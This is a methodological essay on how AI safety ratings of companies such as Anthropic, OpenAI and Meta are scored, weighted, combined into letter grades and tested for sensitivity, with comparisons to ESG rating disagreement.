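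Weights within a dimension aren't fixed, so reviewers can agree on every fact and still give different grades. Suppose two reviewers both think that a company's whistleblowing policy deserves a B (3.0) and its treatment of actual whistleblowers deserves an F (0). If one reviewer weights them equally, the company gets 1.5, about a C-. If the other gives the treatment of whistleblowers four times the weight of the policy, it gets 0.6, close to a D-. Both positions are defensible, but a reader who sees only the average of the two scores can't tell what the reviewers disagreed about.

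Letting reviewers weigh evidence as they choose can also lead to uneven treatment. The evidence on military use covered all nine companies, yet the reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic. xAI had committed to military work "without ideological constraints". Its F for current harms may partly reflect this, but the published comments attribute the grade to sexualised images of minors. A rubric would have required reviewers to score military use for every company.

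Reviewers grade only the dimensions that match their expertise, which makes a company's grades harder to compare across dimensions. A low grade may come from stricter reviewers, worse practice or both. With only seven reviewers, one person can also have a lot of influence. If three people grade a dimension and one of them lowers a grade from B to C, the average falls by a third of a point, enough to turn a C+ into a C.

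The two procedures can be roughly compared on the safety-frameworks dimension, because the panel considered the same subjects as SaferAI. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%, partly because the wording of Google DeepMind's framework leaves the company more discretion. The panel put Google DeepMind ahead, with a C to Meta's C-. The companies had updated their frameworks between the two assessments, so the difference in procedure may not fully explain the different rankings. SaferAI's one-point gap is also too small to mean much, since a different level on one or two indicators could reverse it.

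### Getting raters to agree

The most direct check on a scoring procedure is to have two people score the same evidence without seeing each other's answers. The simplest result to report is the percentage of indicators on which they agree. That percentage can be misleading when most answers are the same, because two people who nearly always say "no" will agree most of the time even if they are guessing.

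A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the agreement the scorers reached with the agreement they would have reached by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two people score a pair of invented companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators:

| | Company A | Company B |
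|---|---|---|
| Both scorers say yes | 30 | 4 |
| Only the first says yes | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second says yes | 10 | 10 |
| Both say no | 50 | 76 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 52% | 76% |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.17 |

For Company A, each scorer says yes 40 times out of 100. By chance, both would say yes 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and both would say no 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so they would agree 52% of the time. They actually agree 80% of the time, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.58.

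Company B has the same 80% agreement but a far lower kappa. Both scorers give it 14 points, which is what xAI and Midjourney actually scored in the Transparency Index, but only four of those points are for the same indicators. Someone who compared only the totals would think the scorers agreed perfectly. A rater should therefore check agreement indicator by indicator, especially for companies that disclose little. For a graded scale like SaferAI's, raters can use a weighted kappa, which counts 25% against 50% as a smaller disagreement than 0% against 90%.

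SaferAI's procedure falls short of double scoring. One researcher first scored three dimensions, and another first scored risk governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores and the reasons for them, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. Review catches mistakes, but reviewers tend to accept a score once they have read a plausible reason for it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people might disagree about some scores, but they don't report an agreement statistic, so readers can't tell how often the team disagreed before the discussion.

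Dividing the work by dimension also makes it harder to tell differences between dimensions from differences between scorers. The best existing practices would earn a company 75% for risk governance, but no more than 54% in any other dimension. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies can borrow governance practices from older industries more easily than other practices. That is plausible, but the first scorer for governance could also have been more generous. The team could have ruled this out by having two people score a sample from every dimension.

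The AI Safety Index has several reviewers but doesn't report how closely they agree. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, which probably helps reviewers be frank about powerful companies. But readers can't tell whether a C+ means that three reviewers all chose C+ or that they chose B+, C+ and D+. The published comments show that reviewers sometimes differed. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers. The institute could publish the highest and lowest grade each company received on each dimension without naming the reviewers.

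Raters can also use fixed sample cases. Gary King and colleagues (2004) developed these for surveys in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* and called them anchoring vignettes. People in different countries may mean different things when they say they have "some" influence over their government, so the researchers asked respondents to rate several invented people as well as themselves. Chinese respondents reported more political influence than Mexican respondents, but the order reversed after the researchers adjusted for how each group had rated the invented people.

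The same method would suit a panel of reviewers. Suppose the reviewers first grade an invented company, then a real one. One gives the invented company a B and the real one a C+, and another gives both a C. The first reviewer gave the real company the higher grade but ranked it below the invented one, while the second ranked the two equally. The method works only if each reviewer applies the same standard to both companies, so the description of the invented company should be as detailed as the real evidence. It would be especially useful for the AI Safety Index, because the grades for the invented company would show whether the people grading one dimension are stricter than those grading another.

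SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute don't describe using such cases. The closest equivalent is the example disclosure that Wan and colleagues attach to each indicator. It shows every scorer the same example of a sufficient answer, but it doesn't measure how strict each scorer is.

### Choosing between rubrics and expert judgement

The main advantage of a detailed rubric is that other people can repeat the scoring and find errors in it. For example, SaferAI uses three indicators to score the measurable warning signs that should trigger stronger safeguards. Meta scores 50%, 0% and 25% on them, weighted at 45%, 45% and 10%. The weighted average is 25%, but Stelling and colleagues give 33%. They also give Meta 30% for the whole dimension in one place and 27% in another. Correcting the first figure would lower Meta's overall score by less than half a point, so neither error matters much.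 But readers could not find a similar error in the AI Safety Index, because they never see the individual grades.

Experts are better at noticing problems that a checklist omits. The AI Safety Index has an indicator for published safety research, which a scorer with a checklist could assess by counting papers. One reviewer instead asked whether the research would work. Much of it is on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and the reviewer argued that "detection is not prevention" and that studying a model's internals ignores how people use the model. Others may disagree, but the objection is more informative than a count of papers.

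Letting reviewers look beyond the list can also make grades misleading. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published a safety framework, yet each got a D- in that dimension, partly because reviewers gave them credit for having dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek and Mistral, which also have no framework, each got an F. A safety team deserves some credit, but readers could easily take the D- to mean that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have a poor framework, when they have published none.

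Reviewers also know which company they are grading, so its reputation can influence how they read an ambiguous passage. Hiding the company's name wouldn't help much, because the evidence is full of product names. SaferAI's scorers know the names too, but they have to quote a passage for each score, which makes it harder to rely on a general impression.

*A grading rubric for AI safety frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes a middle approach, with seven broad criteria, each graded from A to F. Stelling and colleagues object that a criterion such as "robustness" doesn't specify which practices would satisfy it. That is a drawback for a company trying to improve, but broad criteria let experts judge whether a threshold is sensible, whereas SaferAI's scorers can only record that it exists.

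For a new rating, it would be sensible to start with a rubric and have two people independently score at least a sample of the indicators. Experts could then raise or lower a dimension score by a limited amount, such as one letter step, as long as they published a reason. Readers would see both the original score and the change. If the experts kept making the same adjustment, the rater would know which indicator to add to the next edition.

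## Combining dimension scores into one grade

Once each dimension has a score, a rater can combine the scores into an overall score in several ways, which don't always rank the companies in the same order. Statisticians have long argued about which way is best, because international bodies publish combined scores for countries on subjects such as technology and the environment. Much of their advice is in the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, produced with the European Commission. The OECD was still following the handbook's steps for its own indexes in 2023.

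### Weighted averages

The most common method is to multiply each dimension score by its weight and add up the results:

overall score = (w₁ × s₁) + (w₂ × s₂) + … + (wₙ × sₙ)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the dimension scores, and w₁ to wₙ are their weights, which add up to 1. Stelling and colleagues give each of SaferAI's four dimensions a weight of a quarter. Anthropic has 26% for risk identification, 21% for risk analysis and evaluation, 41% for risk treatment and 49% for risk governance, so its overall score is

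(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 = 34.25

which they publish as 34%. OpenAI's scores of 32%, 28%, 38% and 35% average 33.25, published as 33%.

Giving every dimension equal weight is still a choice, and it is no more neutral than giving every indicator equal weight. The AI Safety Index gives existential safety, with 4 indicators, the same sixth of the overall score as information sharing, with 10. If all 37 indicators counted equally instead, existential safety would carry 11% of the score and information sharing 27%. According to the OECD handbook, weights are value judgements whichever method produces them.

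The weights in an average also determine how much a gain on one dimension offsets a loss on another. With equal weights, a company can make up for losing ten points on risk analysis by gaining ten on governance. When setting weights, a rater should therefore ask how much better governance would have to be to make up for worse risk analysis, rather than the more natural question of how important governance is.

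One transparent way to set weights is to ask several experts to each divide 100 points among the dimensions, then average their answers. This would work for the AI Safety Index's six dimensions but not for SaferAI's 65 indicators, because the OECD finds that people struggle to divide points among more than about ten or twelve items. Experts may also give the most points to the dimensions they think are most neglected. Existential safety could easily get extra weight this way because it has the lowest grades in the index.

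The OECD also argues that ordinary voters, more than specialists, should choose between very broad goals. Weighing today's harms against a possible future catastrophe seems to be such a choice. AI researchers can judge how well a company prepares for each, but they have no special authority on how much each should count.

A practice can carry more weight than it appears to if it earns credit in two dimensions. In the AI Safety Index, signing the 2024 Seoul commitments is an indicator under information sharing. The Future of Life Institute says companies with no safety framework also got some credit in the safety-frameworks dimension for signing relevant commitments, so one signature can count twice. This isn't always a mistake, since two related indicators may measure different things, but a rater should look for such overlaps before setting the weights.

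### How an average hides a weakness

An average allows compensation, meaning that a high score in one dimension can make up for a low score in another. SaferAI gives both xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA an overall score of 16%. NVIDIA's lowest dimension score is 11%, but xAI has only 5% for risk treatment, the dimension that covers the safeguards themselves. xAI's 22% for risk identification and 21% for risk analysis make up the difference.

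An average lets a high score in one dimension compensate for a low score in another. Companies can therefore improve wherever they can do so most cheaply. Averaging also limits the effect of scoring errors, since a mistake of eight points in one of four dimensions moves the overall score by only two. An average is also easy to check, which matters for a rating that depends on public trust. But for the same reason that it limits errors, a single incident barely moves it, however serious the incident is.

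The case for averaging is strongest when the value of improving one dimension doesn't depend on the others. The OECD gives air pollution as an example where this condition fails, because in laboratory experiments several acidifying pollutants together harmed plants much more than the sum of their separate effects.

AI safety practices depend on each other. If a company only vaguely defines the warning signs that should trigger stronger safeguards, nobody can tell when those safeguards are due, so even excellent ones may come too late. Averaging the dimension scores still gives the company full credit for those safeguards.

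### The geometric mean

A rater can limit compensation by multiplying the scores instead of adding them. With n equally weighted dimensions, the geometric mean is the nth root of their product. With unequal weights, the rater raises each score to the power of its weight before multiplying:

overall score = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₙ^wₙ

For Anthropic, the fourth root of 26 × 21 × 41 × 49 is about 32.4. For OpenAI, the fourth root of 32 × 28 × 38 × 35 is about 33.0. OpenAI moves into first place because its scores are more even. Its lowest is 28%, while Anthropic's lowest is 21%, for risk analysis and evaluation. The published dimension scores are rounded to whole numbers, but OpenAI would lose first place only if most of the rounding errors favoured Anthropic.

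The geometric mean also separates companies that look the same on average:

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34.3 | 32.4 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33.3 | 33.0 |
| Amazon | 11 | 16 | 23 | 22 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 24 | 18.0 | 15.7 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16.0 | 13.9 |
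| NVIDIA | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 15.5 | 14.9 |

Amazon and Microsoft have the same average, but Microsoft has a lower geometric mean because it scored only 7% for risk identification. Using the geometric mean also moves NVIDIA above xAI.

The OECD gives a more extreme example of the effect. A country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 has the same average as one that scores 6 on all four measures, but its geometric mean is 2.14 rather than 6.

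The main argument for the geometric mean is that it gives companies more reason to raise their lowest scores. Under the average, xAI would gain 2.5 points overall from a ten-point improvement in any dimension. Under the geometric mean, ten more points for risk treatment would raise its overall score from 13.9 to 18.2, but ten more for risk identification would raise it only to 15.2.

This sensitivity to low scores also makes the geometric mean fragile. If a scorer had given xAI 10% for risk treatment instead of 5%, xAI's overall score would have been almost a fifth higher. A zero in any dimension makes the overall score zero. If an F counted as 0, the six companies that fail existential safety in the AI Safety Index would all score 0 overall, and Meta would score no higher than Mistral.

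A rater could avoid zeros by starting the scale at a higher number, but that can change the ranking. If SaferAI's scale ran from 100 to 200 instead of from 0 to 100, Anthropic's geometric mean would be 133.8 and OpenAI's 133.2, which would put Anthropic back in front. The geometric mean therefore makes sense only if zero means "none". SaferAI's 0% comes fairly close, since it means that a framework doesn't mention the subject. School grades don't meet this condition, because an A (4 points) doesn't represent four times as much as a D (1 point).

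The geometric mean still allows some compensation. If a company's score halves in one dimension and doubles in another of equal weight, its overall score stays the same. Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024) make the same point about all power means, the family of averages that includes the ordinary and geometric means. Each is an ordinary average of transformed scores (logarithms, for the geometric mean), so high scores can still offset low ones on the transformed scale.

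### Caps and minimum requirements

A rater may decide that no amount of good work in one dimension can make up for failure in another. In that case, the OECD advises against both kinds of mean. Its handbook's alternative is to compare countries in pairs and count how many indicators favour each one. On SaferAI's four dimensions, this method gives a tie between Anthropic and OpenAI, since each leads in two. Pairwise counting ignores the size of each lead, so one point counts as much as thirty. It can also produce a cycle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A.

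Caps and minimum requirements are simpler. A cap limits how high the overall grade can be when a chosen dimension is weak. A minimum requirement sets the score a company must reach in each dimension to earn a given overall grade.

*Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2026) describes the AI Pluralism Index, which averages four equally weighted groups of indicators on how far the people affected by AI can influence it. Mushkani recommends also setting a minimum score for each group for buyers and safety-critical uses. This seems sensible, because a list of disqualifying weaknesses is more useful than a ranking to a hospital choosing a supplier.

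The AI Safety Index has no cap, but its existential safety dimension is the obvious place for one. The best grade there is a D+. Under a strict cap, a company's overall grade couldn't be higher than its existential safety grade. A softer cap would allow it to be up to one full letter higher. The two versions would have the following effects on the companies that passed overall in Summer 2026:

| Company | Published grade | Existential safety | With strict cap | With one-letter cap |
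|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | D | C |
| Meta | D+ | F | F | D |
| Z.ai | D- | F | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | F | D- |

The strict cap lowers every grade in the table, while the softer one lowers only Meta's. The effect of a minimum requirement depends just as much on where the rater sets it. If a company needed at least a D in every dimension to get a C overall, the three leaders would keep their grades, but if it needed at least a C-, all three would lose them.

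The argument for the strict cap is that existential safety covers preparation for disasters that might be irreversible. Good privacy practices and reliable watermarks are valuable, but they would help little if a company lost control of a system more capable than people. Currently, Anthropic's B+ for information sharing partly offsets its D+ for existential safety. A reader who sees only the overall C+ might reasonably assume that Anthropic is mediocre in every dimension.

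The strict cap, however, would fail six companies and hide the differences among them. Meta would still get an F however much it improved its whistleblower protection, testing and privacy. The grade would also depend on the reviewers' judgement of just four indicators, including the credibility of a plan for systems that don't exist yet. People who think existential risk is remote would probably stop paying attention to the rating.

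A reasonable compromise would be to publish the average with the cap next to it, for example "C+, limited to D+ by existential safety". Readers would see the weak score without losing the information in the average. The rater should also choose the cap before the grades come in, because afterwards the rater can easily see which companies a given cap would hurt.

### From a number to a letter

The AI Safety Index gives each letter grade a numerical value, with an A- worth 3.7, a B+ 3.3, a B 3.0, and so on down to 0.7 for a D-. The Future of Life Institute doesn't say how it grades a score between two of these values, but the tables suggest that a company gets the highest grade whose value its score reaches. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ because it is below the 2.7 for a B-. Similarly, OpenAI's 2.28 is a C because it is below the 2.3 for a C+, and xAI's 0.65 is an F because it is below the 0.7 for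 a D-.

All 24 overall grades in the last three editions' score tables fit this rule, including those on the Future of Life Institute's page for Summer 2025. Rounding to the nearest value instead would raise six of the nine grades in Summer 2026:

| Company | Score | Published grade | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
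| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

One of the edition's main findings depends on how scores are rounded. The Future of Life Institute concludes that poor safety is a global problem because three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. Axios reported the same three failures. If scores were rounded to the nearest grade, only Mistral would fail. The conclusion may still be right, since scores of 0.65 and 0.47 are very low under either rule, but the three Fs aren't strong evidence for it.

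Requiring a company to reach the full value of a grade is defensible and suits a rating based on absolute standards. Rounding to the nearest value describes the score more accurately. Either rule is fine if the rater states it. The index's page on the Future of Life Institute website gives values only for the whole letters A, B, C, D and F, so someone who reads only that page can't work out why 2.28 is a C.

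OpenAI's recent grades show how a grade boundary can exaggerate a small change in score. In the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a score of 2.31 and a C+. Half a year later, its score was 2.28 and its grade was a C. The winter score was so close to the boundary that OpenAI could have received a C if one reviewer had given it a B- instead of a B in a single dimension.

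The Summer 2026 table marks OpenAI's grade with a downward arrow. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07 and Alibaba Cloud's by 0.11, both larger declines than OpenAI's, but neither company has an arrow because its letter grade stayed the same. A reader who used the arrows to find companies that had got worse would miss both.

OpenAI's small overall change also hides larger changes within the dimensions, which nearly cancelled out. Between the two editions, its grade fell from B to C+ for risk assessment, from C+ to C for governance and from B to B- for information sharing. It rose from C- to C for current harms and from D to D+ for existential safety. Only its safety-frameworks grade stayed the same.

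The summer report gives OpenAI's score of 2.28 two different grades, a C in the score table and a C+ in the text introducing the results. Axios reported a C. The C+ is probably left over from the winter report, which has an almost identical sentence with a C+ and 2.31. A rater can prevent mistakes like this by generating every letter from the score automatically instead of copying letters by hand.

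Almost everyone understands letter grades, and most readers learn more from a C+ than from a 2.66. But the grades cover ranges of different widths. An F covers everything below 0.7, while a D- runs only from 0.7 up to 1.0. As a result, xAI and Mistral both get an F although their scores are 0.32 apart, while Z.ai passes with a score only 0.23 above xAI's. It would help to print the number next to the letter everywhere, and to base the arrows on changes in the number that are large enough to matter.

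### Publishing only the dimension scores

Every rule so far requires debatable choices, so some people would rather not combine the scores at all. The OECD handbook describes a long-running dispute between "aggregators" and "non-aggregators". Non-aggregators would publish a good set of indicators without combining them, mainly because they consider any choice of weights arbitrary. The handbook also warns that a combined score may "disguise serious failings in some dimensions" and make it harder to see what needs fixing.

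The argument against an overall grade is fairly strong for AI companies. A regulator worried about catastrophic risks and a parent worried about a chatbot have little reason to agree on weights, and a C+ doesn't clearly tell either of them how a company handles the risk they care about. Without an overall grade, OpenAI would have had to explain five changed grades instead of one drop from C+ to C. Companies would also find it harder to advertise an overall first place earned with a C+.

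Aggregators reply that a single result can be meaningful and that it gets attention. Axios's coverage of the Summer 2026 edition supports the second point, since it reported the companies' overall grades and rankings. Six separate tables would probably have received less coverage, which would be a loss if the aim is to put pressure on companies through their reputations.

A practical reason to publish an overall score is that readers will otherwise calculate their own, probably less accurately. The Summer 2026 report gives dimension grades only as letters, so a reader would have to convert them into numbers and average them. This produces a total below the published score for all nine companies, because each letter is converted to the lowest score that earns it. Google DeepMind would fall from 2.01 to 1.95, and its grade from C to C-. Z.ai would fall from 0.88 to 0.57 and Alibaba Cloud from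 0.87 to 0.68, which would reverse their order and give both an F.

Z.ai loses so much because an F in the table can stand for a score above zero. It has three Fs, a C-, a D- and a D. If all three Fs were zeros, its overall score would be at most about 0.72, even if its other three scores were just short of the next grade. Its published score is 0.88, so some reviewers must have given it better than an F in dimensions where the table shows one.

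Raters should publish each dimension score to two decimals, even if they leave out the overall score. Those who include it should also print the formula next to the ranking, so that readers who prefer other weights, a geometric mean or a cap can calculate their own overall score.

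## Testing how far the ranking depends on the method

A rater can test how much the ranking depends on the weights and formula by recalculating it with equally reasonable alternatives. Statisticians call this a sensitivity test. If a small change puts a different company first, the rater should describe the two companies as roughly level. Readers can run some of these tests on SaferAI's ratings, because Stelling and colleagues publish every dimension score.

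### Changing the weights

Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point when all four dimensions have equal weight. This lead comes mostly from risk governance, where Anthropic scores 49% and OpenAI scores 35%. OpenAI scores higher on the other three dimensions combined, with a total of 98 to Anthropic's 88.

Let g be the weight of governance, with the rest shared equally, so that each of the other dimensions has a weight of (1 − g) ÷ 3. Then:

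Anthropic = 49g + 88(1 − g) ÷ 3

OpenAI = 35g + 98(1 − g) ÷ 3

Anthropic's lead = 14g − 10(1 − g) ÷ 3

The lead is zero when 42g = 10(1 − g), so g = 10 ÷ 52, or about 19.2%. If governance has a lower weight than that, OpenAI comes first. A rater who cares more about safeguards than governance could easily give governance a weight of 15%, and OpenAI would then lead by 0.7 points.

The same calculation works for the other dimensions:

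| Dimension | Current weight | OpenAI leads if the weight is |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 25% | above 36% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 25% | above 34% |
| Risk treatment | 25% | (Anthropic leads at any weight) |
| Risk governance | 25% | below 19% |

These thresholds are approximate, because the published scores are whole numbers. In the worst case, rounding alone could account for the entire one-point lead.

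A fuller test changes all four weights at once. Anthropic leads in about 57% of all possible sets of weights, counted equally. Many of those sets are unreasonable because they give one dimension nearly all the weight. If each weight has to stay between 15% and 35%, Anthropic leads in about 80% of the sets. These results favor Anthropic for first place, but not strongly.

### Leaving something out

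Another test is to drop one dimension and average the rest. This is harsher than adjusting a weight, but it quickly shows which companies depend on a single good or bad result. The table gives each company's best and worst rank when each of SaferAI's four dimensions is left out in turn:

| Company | Overall score | Rank | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 1 | 1–2 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2 | 1–2 |
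| G42 | 24% | 3 | 3–5 |
| Meta | 21% | 4 | 3–6 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 5 | 3–7 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 6 (tied) | 4–9 |
| Amazon | 18% | 6 (tied) | 6–7 |
| xAI | 16% | 8 | 5–9 |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 9 | 8–9 |
| Magic | 11% | 10 | 10–11 |
| Naver | 10% | 11 | 10–12 |
| Cohere | 8% | 12 | 11–12 |

The top two and the bottom three companies stay in their groups no matter which dimension is left out. The ranks of the seven companies in between overlap a lot. Microsoft and Amazon both score 18% overall, but Amazon's rank barely changes, while Microsoft ranks fourth without risk identification and ninth without risk treatment. The overall scores alone don't show that Microsoft's rank is much less settled than Amazon's.

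A rater should also drop indicators one at a time to see whether the ranking changes. Anthropic loses its lead over OpenAI if its advantage on the dropped indicator, multiplied by that indicator's weight, is more than one point. If the indicator carries 1.6% of the overall score, as the one on risk committees did in SaferAI's July 2025 score sheet, the advantage would have to be 64 points, which is large but possible on a scale from 0% to 100%. The indicator for an executive risk officer is a good one to drop first, since Anthropic is the only company whose framework documents a similar position.

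Dropping an indicator can also show that its weight is misleading. In Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, preparing for models that scheme against their developers has the second-largest weight, 21%. But all seven companies score between 2% and 8% on it, so it can't separate any two of them by more than about 1.3 points overall. Support for safety research has a weight of only 14%, but scores range from 0% to 68%, so it can separate two companies by up to 9.5 points. Support for research therefore affects the ranking far more than preparing for scheming does, although Stein-Perlman thinks it matters less.

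Outside auditors check indexes of countries for such problems. The Global Innovation Index ranks 139 economies on 78 indicators, and its developers ask the European Commission's statisticians to audit it before publication. Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index*, found two indicators that had almost no influence on the scores they fed into. A third, on how young a country's population is, had a correlation of −0.76 with the overall score. The auditors warned that this negative correlation makes the ranking more sensitive to the weights. They asked the developers to review the indicator, but acknowledged that young populations may matter for future innovation.

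### Reporting a range instead of one rank

The same audit gives an interval for each country's rank. The statisticians recalculate the index many times, varying the weights, the method of estimating missing data and the averaging formula, and report the range that covers 90% of the results. According to the Joint Research Centre (2025), every published rank fell inside its interval. This test is fairly easy to pass, because a very wide interval would contain almost any rank, so the width of the intervals matters too.

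An AI rater could do the same with much less work, as there are only about ten companies. The test should also vary the averaging formula, because a geometric mean puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic even at equal weights. The rater should decide which alternatives count as reasonable before seeing the results, and publish the list. Otherwise the rater may be tempted to include only variations that don't change the ranking.

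### What outsiders can't test in the AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index is harder to test in this way. Its reviewers grade whole dimensions, so there are no indicator scores to drop or indicator weights to change. Even the Future of Life Institute would have to ask the reviewers how they had weighed the evidence before it could run either test.

The institute has the individual grades, so it could recalculate the ranking with one reviewer left out at a time. Suppose four reviewers give a company an average of 2.0 on a dimension, and one of the four grades is a 3.0. Without that reviewer, the average is (8 − 3) ÷ 3, or 1.67, and the company's overall score falls by about 0.06. Since a reviewer may grade several dimensions, the full effect could be several times larger. The institute keeps the grades confidential, but it could publish the range of ranks from this test without revealing who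 gave which grade.

In the published results, Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 overall. OpenAI is ahead only on risk assessment, where both have a C+, so the gap must be less than 0.4. With the other five dimensions weighted equally, risk assessment would need more than half of the total weight to put OpenAI first. Anthropic's lead is much more secure here than in SaferAI's rating, at least against changes in the weights.

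But Z.ai is in fifth place by only 0.01, with a score of 0.88 to Alibaba Cloud's 0.87. If five people graded a dimension, one of them giving Alibaba Cloud a D+ instead of a D would have been enough to tie the two companies.

In the winter edition, the Future of Life Institute scored five companies within 0.19 points of each other, from xAI in fourth place with 1.17 to Alibaba Cloud in eighth with 0.98. Meta was sixth with 1.10. The summer edition lists Meta's rise from sixth to fourth among its main findings. Meta's score improved to 1.32, but it would have placed fourth even with its old score, because xAI and Z.ai both fell below 1.10.

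### Meta and Google DeepMind in three ratings

Sensitivity tests cover one rater's choices, but different raters can also disagree with each other. Meta and Google DeepMind are the clearest case:

| Rating | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, 2025 | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch, 2025 | 20% | 5% |
| AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | 2.01 | 1.32 |

The AI Lab Watch figures are the ones Stelling and colleagues cite. The July 2025 copy of the site lists Google DeepMind at 21%.

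Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each rating covers, since the other two ratings also count things outside the safety frameworks, such as safety research and model cards. Google DeepMind's framework leaves the company more discretion, while Meta's includes more commitments on modelling how a risk could lead to harm and describes in more detail how the company will monitor models after release. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the ratings "complement rather than contradict each other".

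The category scores in AI Lab Watch largely support this. Google DeepMind's lead there is about 16 points, and roughly 70% of it comes from two categories, risk assessment and support for safety research. Both mainly measure what a company has done, which SaferAI deliberately leaves out. Most of Meta's 5% also comes from research.

Different weights can't explain the disagreement. Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta in all seven AI Lab Watch categories and all six dimensions of the AI Safety Index, so no weighting would put Meta ahead in either. In SaferAI's rating, by contrast, Google DeepMind would rank above Meta if risk treatment counted for more than 34%.

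Calling the two ratings complementary is also a little too generous, because the AI Safety Index's panel preferred Google DeepMind even on safety frameworks alone. The ratings contradict each other unless newer versions of the frameworks explain that preference.

### What a study of ESG ratings found

Researchers have studied this kind of disagreement in ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters such as emissions, working conditions and the make-up of the board. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six large agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies, mainly using data from 2014.

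Correlations between pairs of ESG agencies' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. A company in the top tenth for one ESG agency could be below average for others. Among the environmental, social and governance scores, governance had the lowest average correlation, at 0.30.

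Berg and colleagues then looked for the causes. The agencies had 709 indicators between them, which the researchers sorted into 64 categories, such as water or lobbying. For each agency, they estimated the weights that came closest to reproducing its overall scores. This let them recalculate the ratings and split the disagreement into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
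| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
| Scope | One agency counts lobbying, another doesn't | 38% |
| Weights | Both count lobbying and labour practices, but differ on which matters more | 6% |

The exact split depends on the method, though weights play a minor role in every test. With broader categories, measurement's share rises to 60%, because more of the differences fall inside a category. With a different statistical technique, scope matters as much as measurement.

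Some of the measurement differences are hard to excuse. The agencies' scores for whether the same person is chairperson and chief executive correlated at only 0.59, even though this information is public record.

The researchers also found a halo effect, in which an agency that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in the others. The effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores, after allowing for the company and the category.

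### What carries over to AI

AI raters need to test what they count and how they score it, as well as how they weight it. Weights are the easiest to vary, and they can decide which of two developers with close scores, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, ranks higher. But if AI ratings resemble ESG ratings, most disagreement between raters comes from the other two choices.

The halo effect is a particular worry for the AI Safety Index because one reviewer can grade the same company on several dimensions. Anthropic leads on five of the six dimensions. It may well deserve to, but reviewers' good general impression of the company would produce the same pattern. Having different people grade each dimension would reduce the risk but require a larger panel. The institute could also check its existing grades for signs of the effect.

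The percentages don't apply to AI safety ratings, because Berg and colleagues had 924 companies and AI raters have around ten. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch share six companies, and their overall scores correlate at about 0.76, higher than for any pair of ESG agencies. Removing Anthropic lowers the correlation to about 0.57, so the sample is too small to split the raters' disagreement into scope, measurement and weights.

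AI ratings share evidence, and the ESG study includes a similar case. Two of its six ratings came from the same provider and probably used much of the same data. Measurement accounted for only 17% of the disagreement between those two.

Credit agencies agree so well partly because they are all predicting a definite outcome, whether a borrower will fail to pay. "Responsible" has no such clear definition, for ESG or for AI. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose a single standard for ESG ratings, arguing that it would fix an imperfect measure in place, make that measure easier for companies to manipulate and discourage anyone from improving it. They also find that ESG ratings contain some real information despite the disagreement between raters, especially about stock returns. AI raters have nothing like stock returns to check their scores against, so they have even less basis for choosing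 one standard now.

### Whether to publish numbers at all

Some people would prefer no numbers because so much depends on judgement. Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, says on the site, "I endorse the words more than the numbers", and calls his scores and weights largely judgement calls.

When Stein-Perlman announced the site, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why it had so many numbers if Stein-Perlman didn't feel great about them. Stein-Perlman replied that they were "much better than nothing" and better than any existing substitute. He said they conveyed a lot of information, and he didn't know of a good way to make them less prominent without losing that information.

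Anders Lindström, the reader who asked what 37% would mean, called it silly to give a score based on guesswork. Three months later, nobody had answered him. The closest thing to an answer came from Oliver Habryka, one of the site's designers, who suggested looking at where companies differ most or where a score is unusually high or low.

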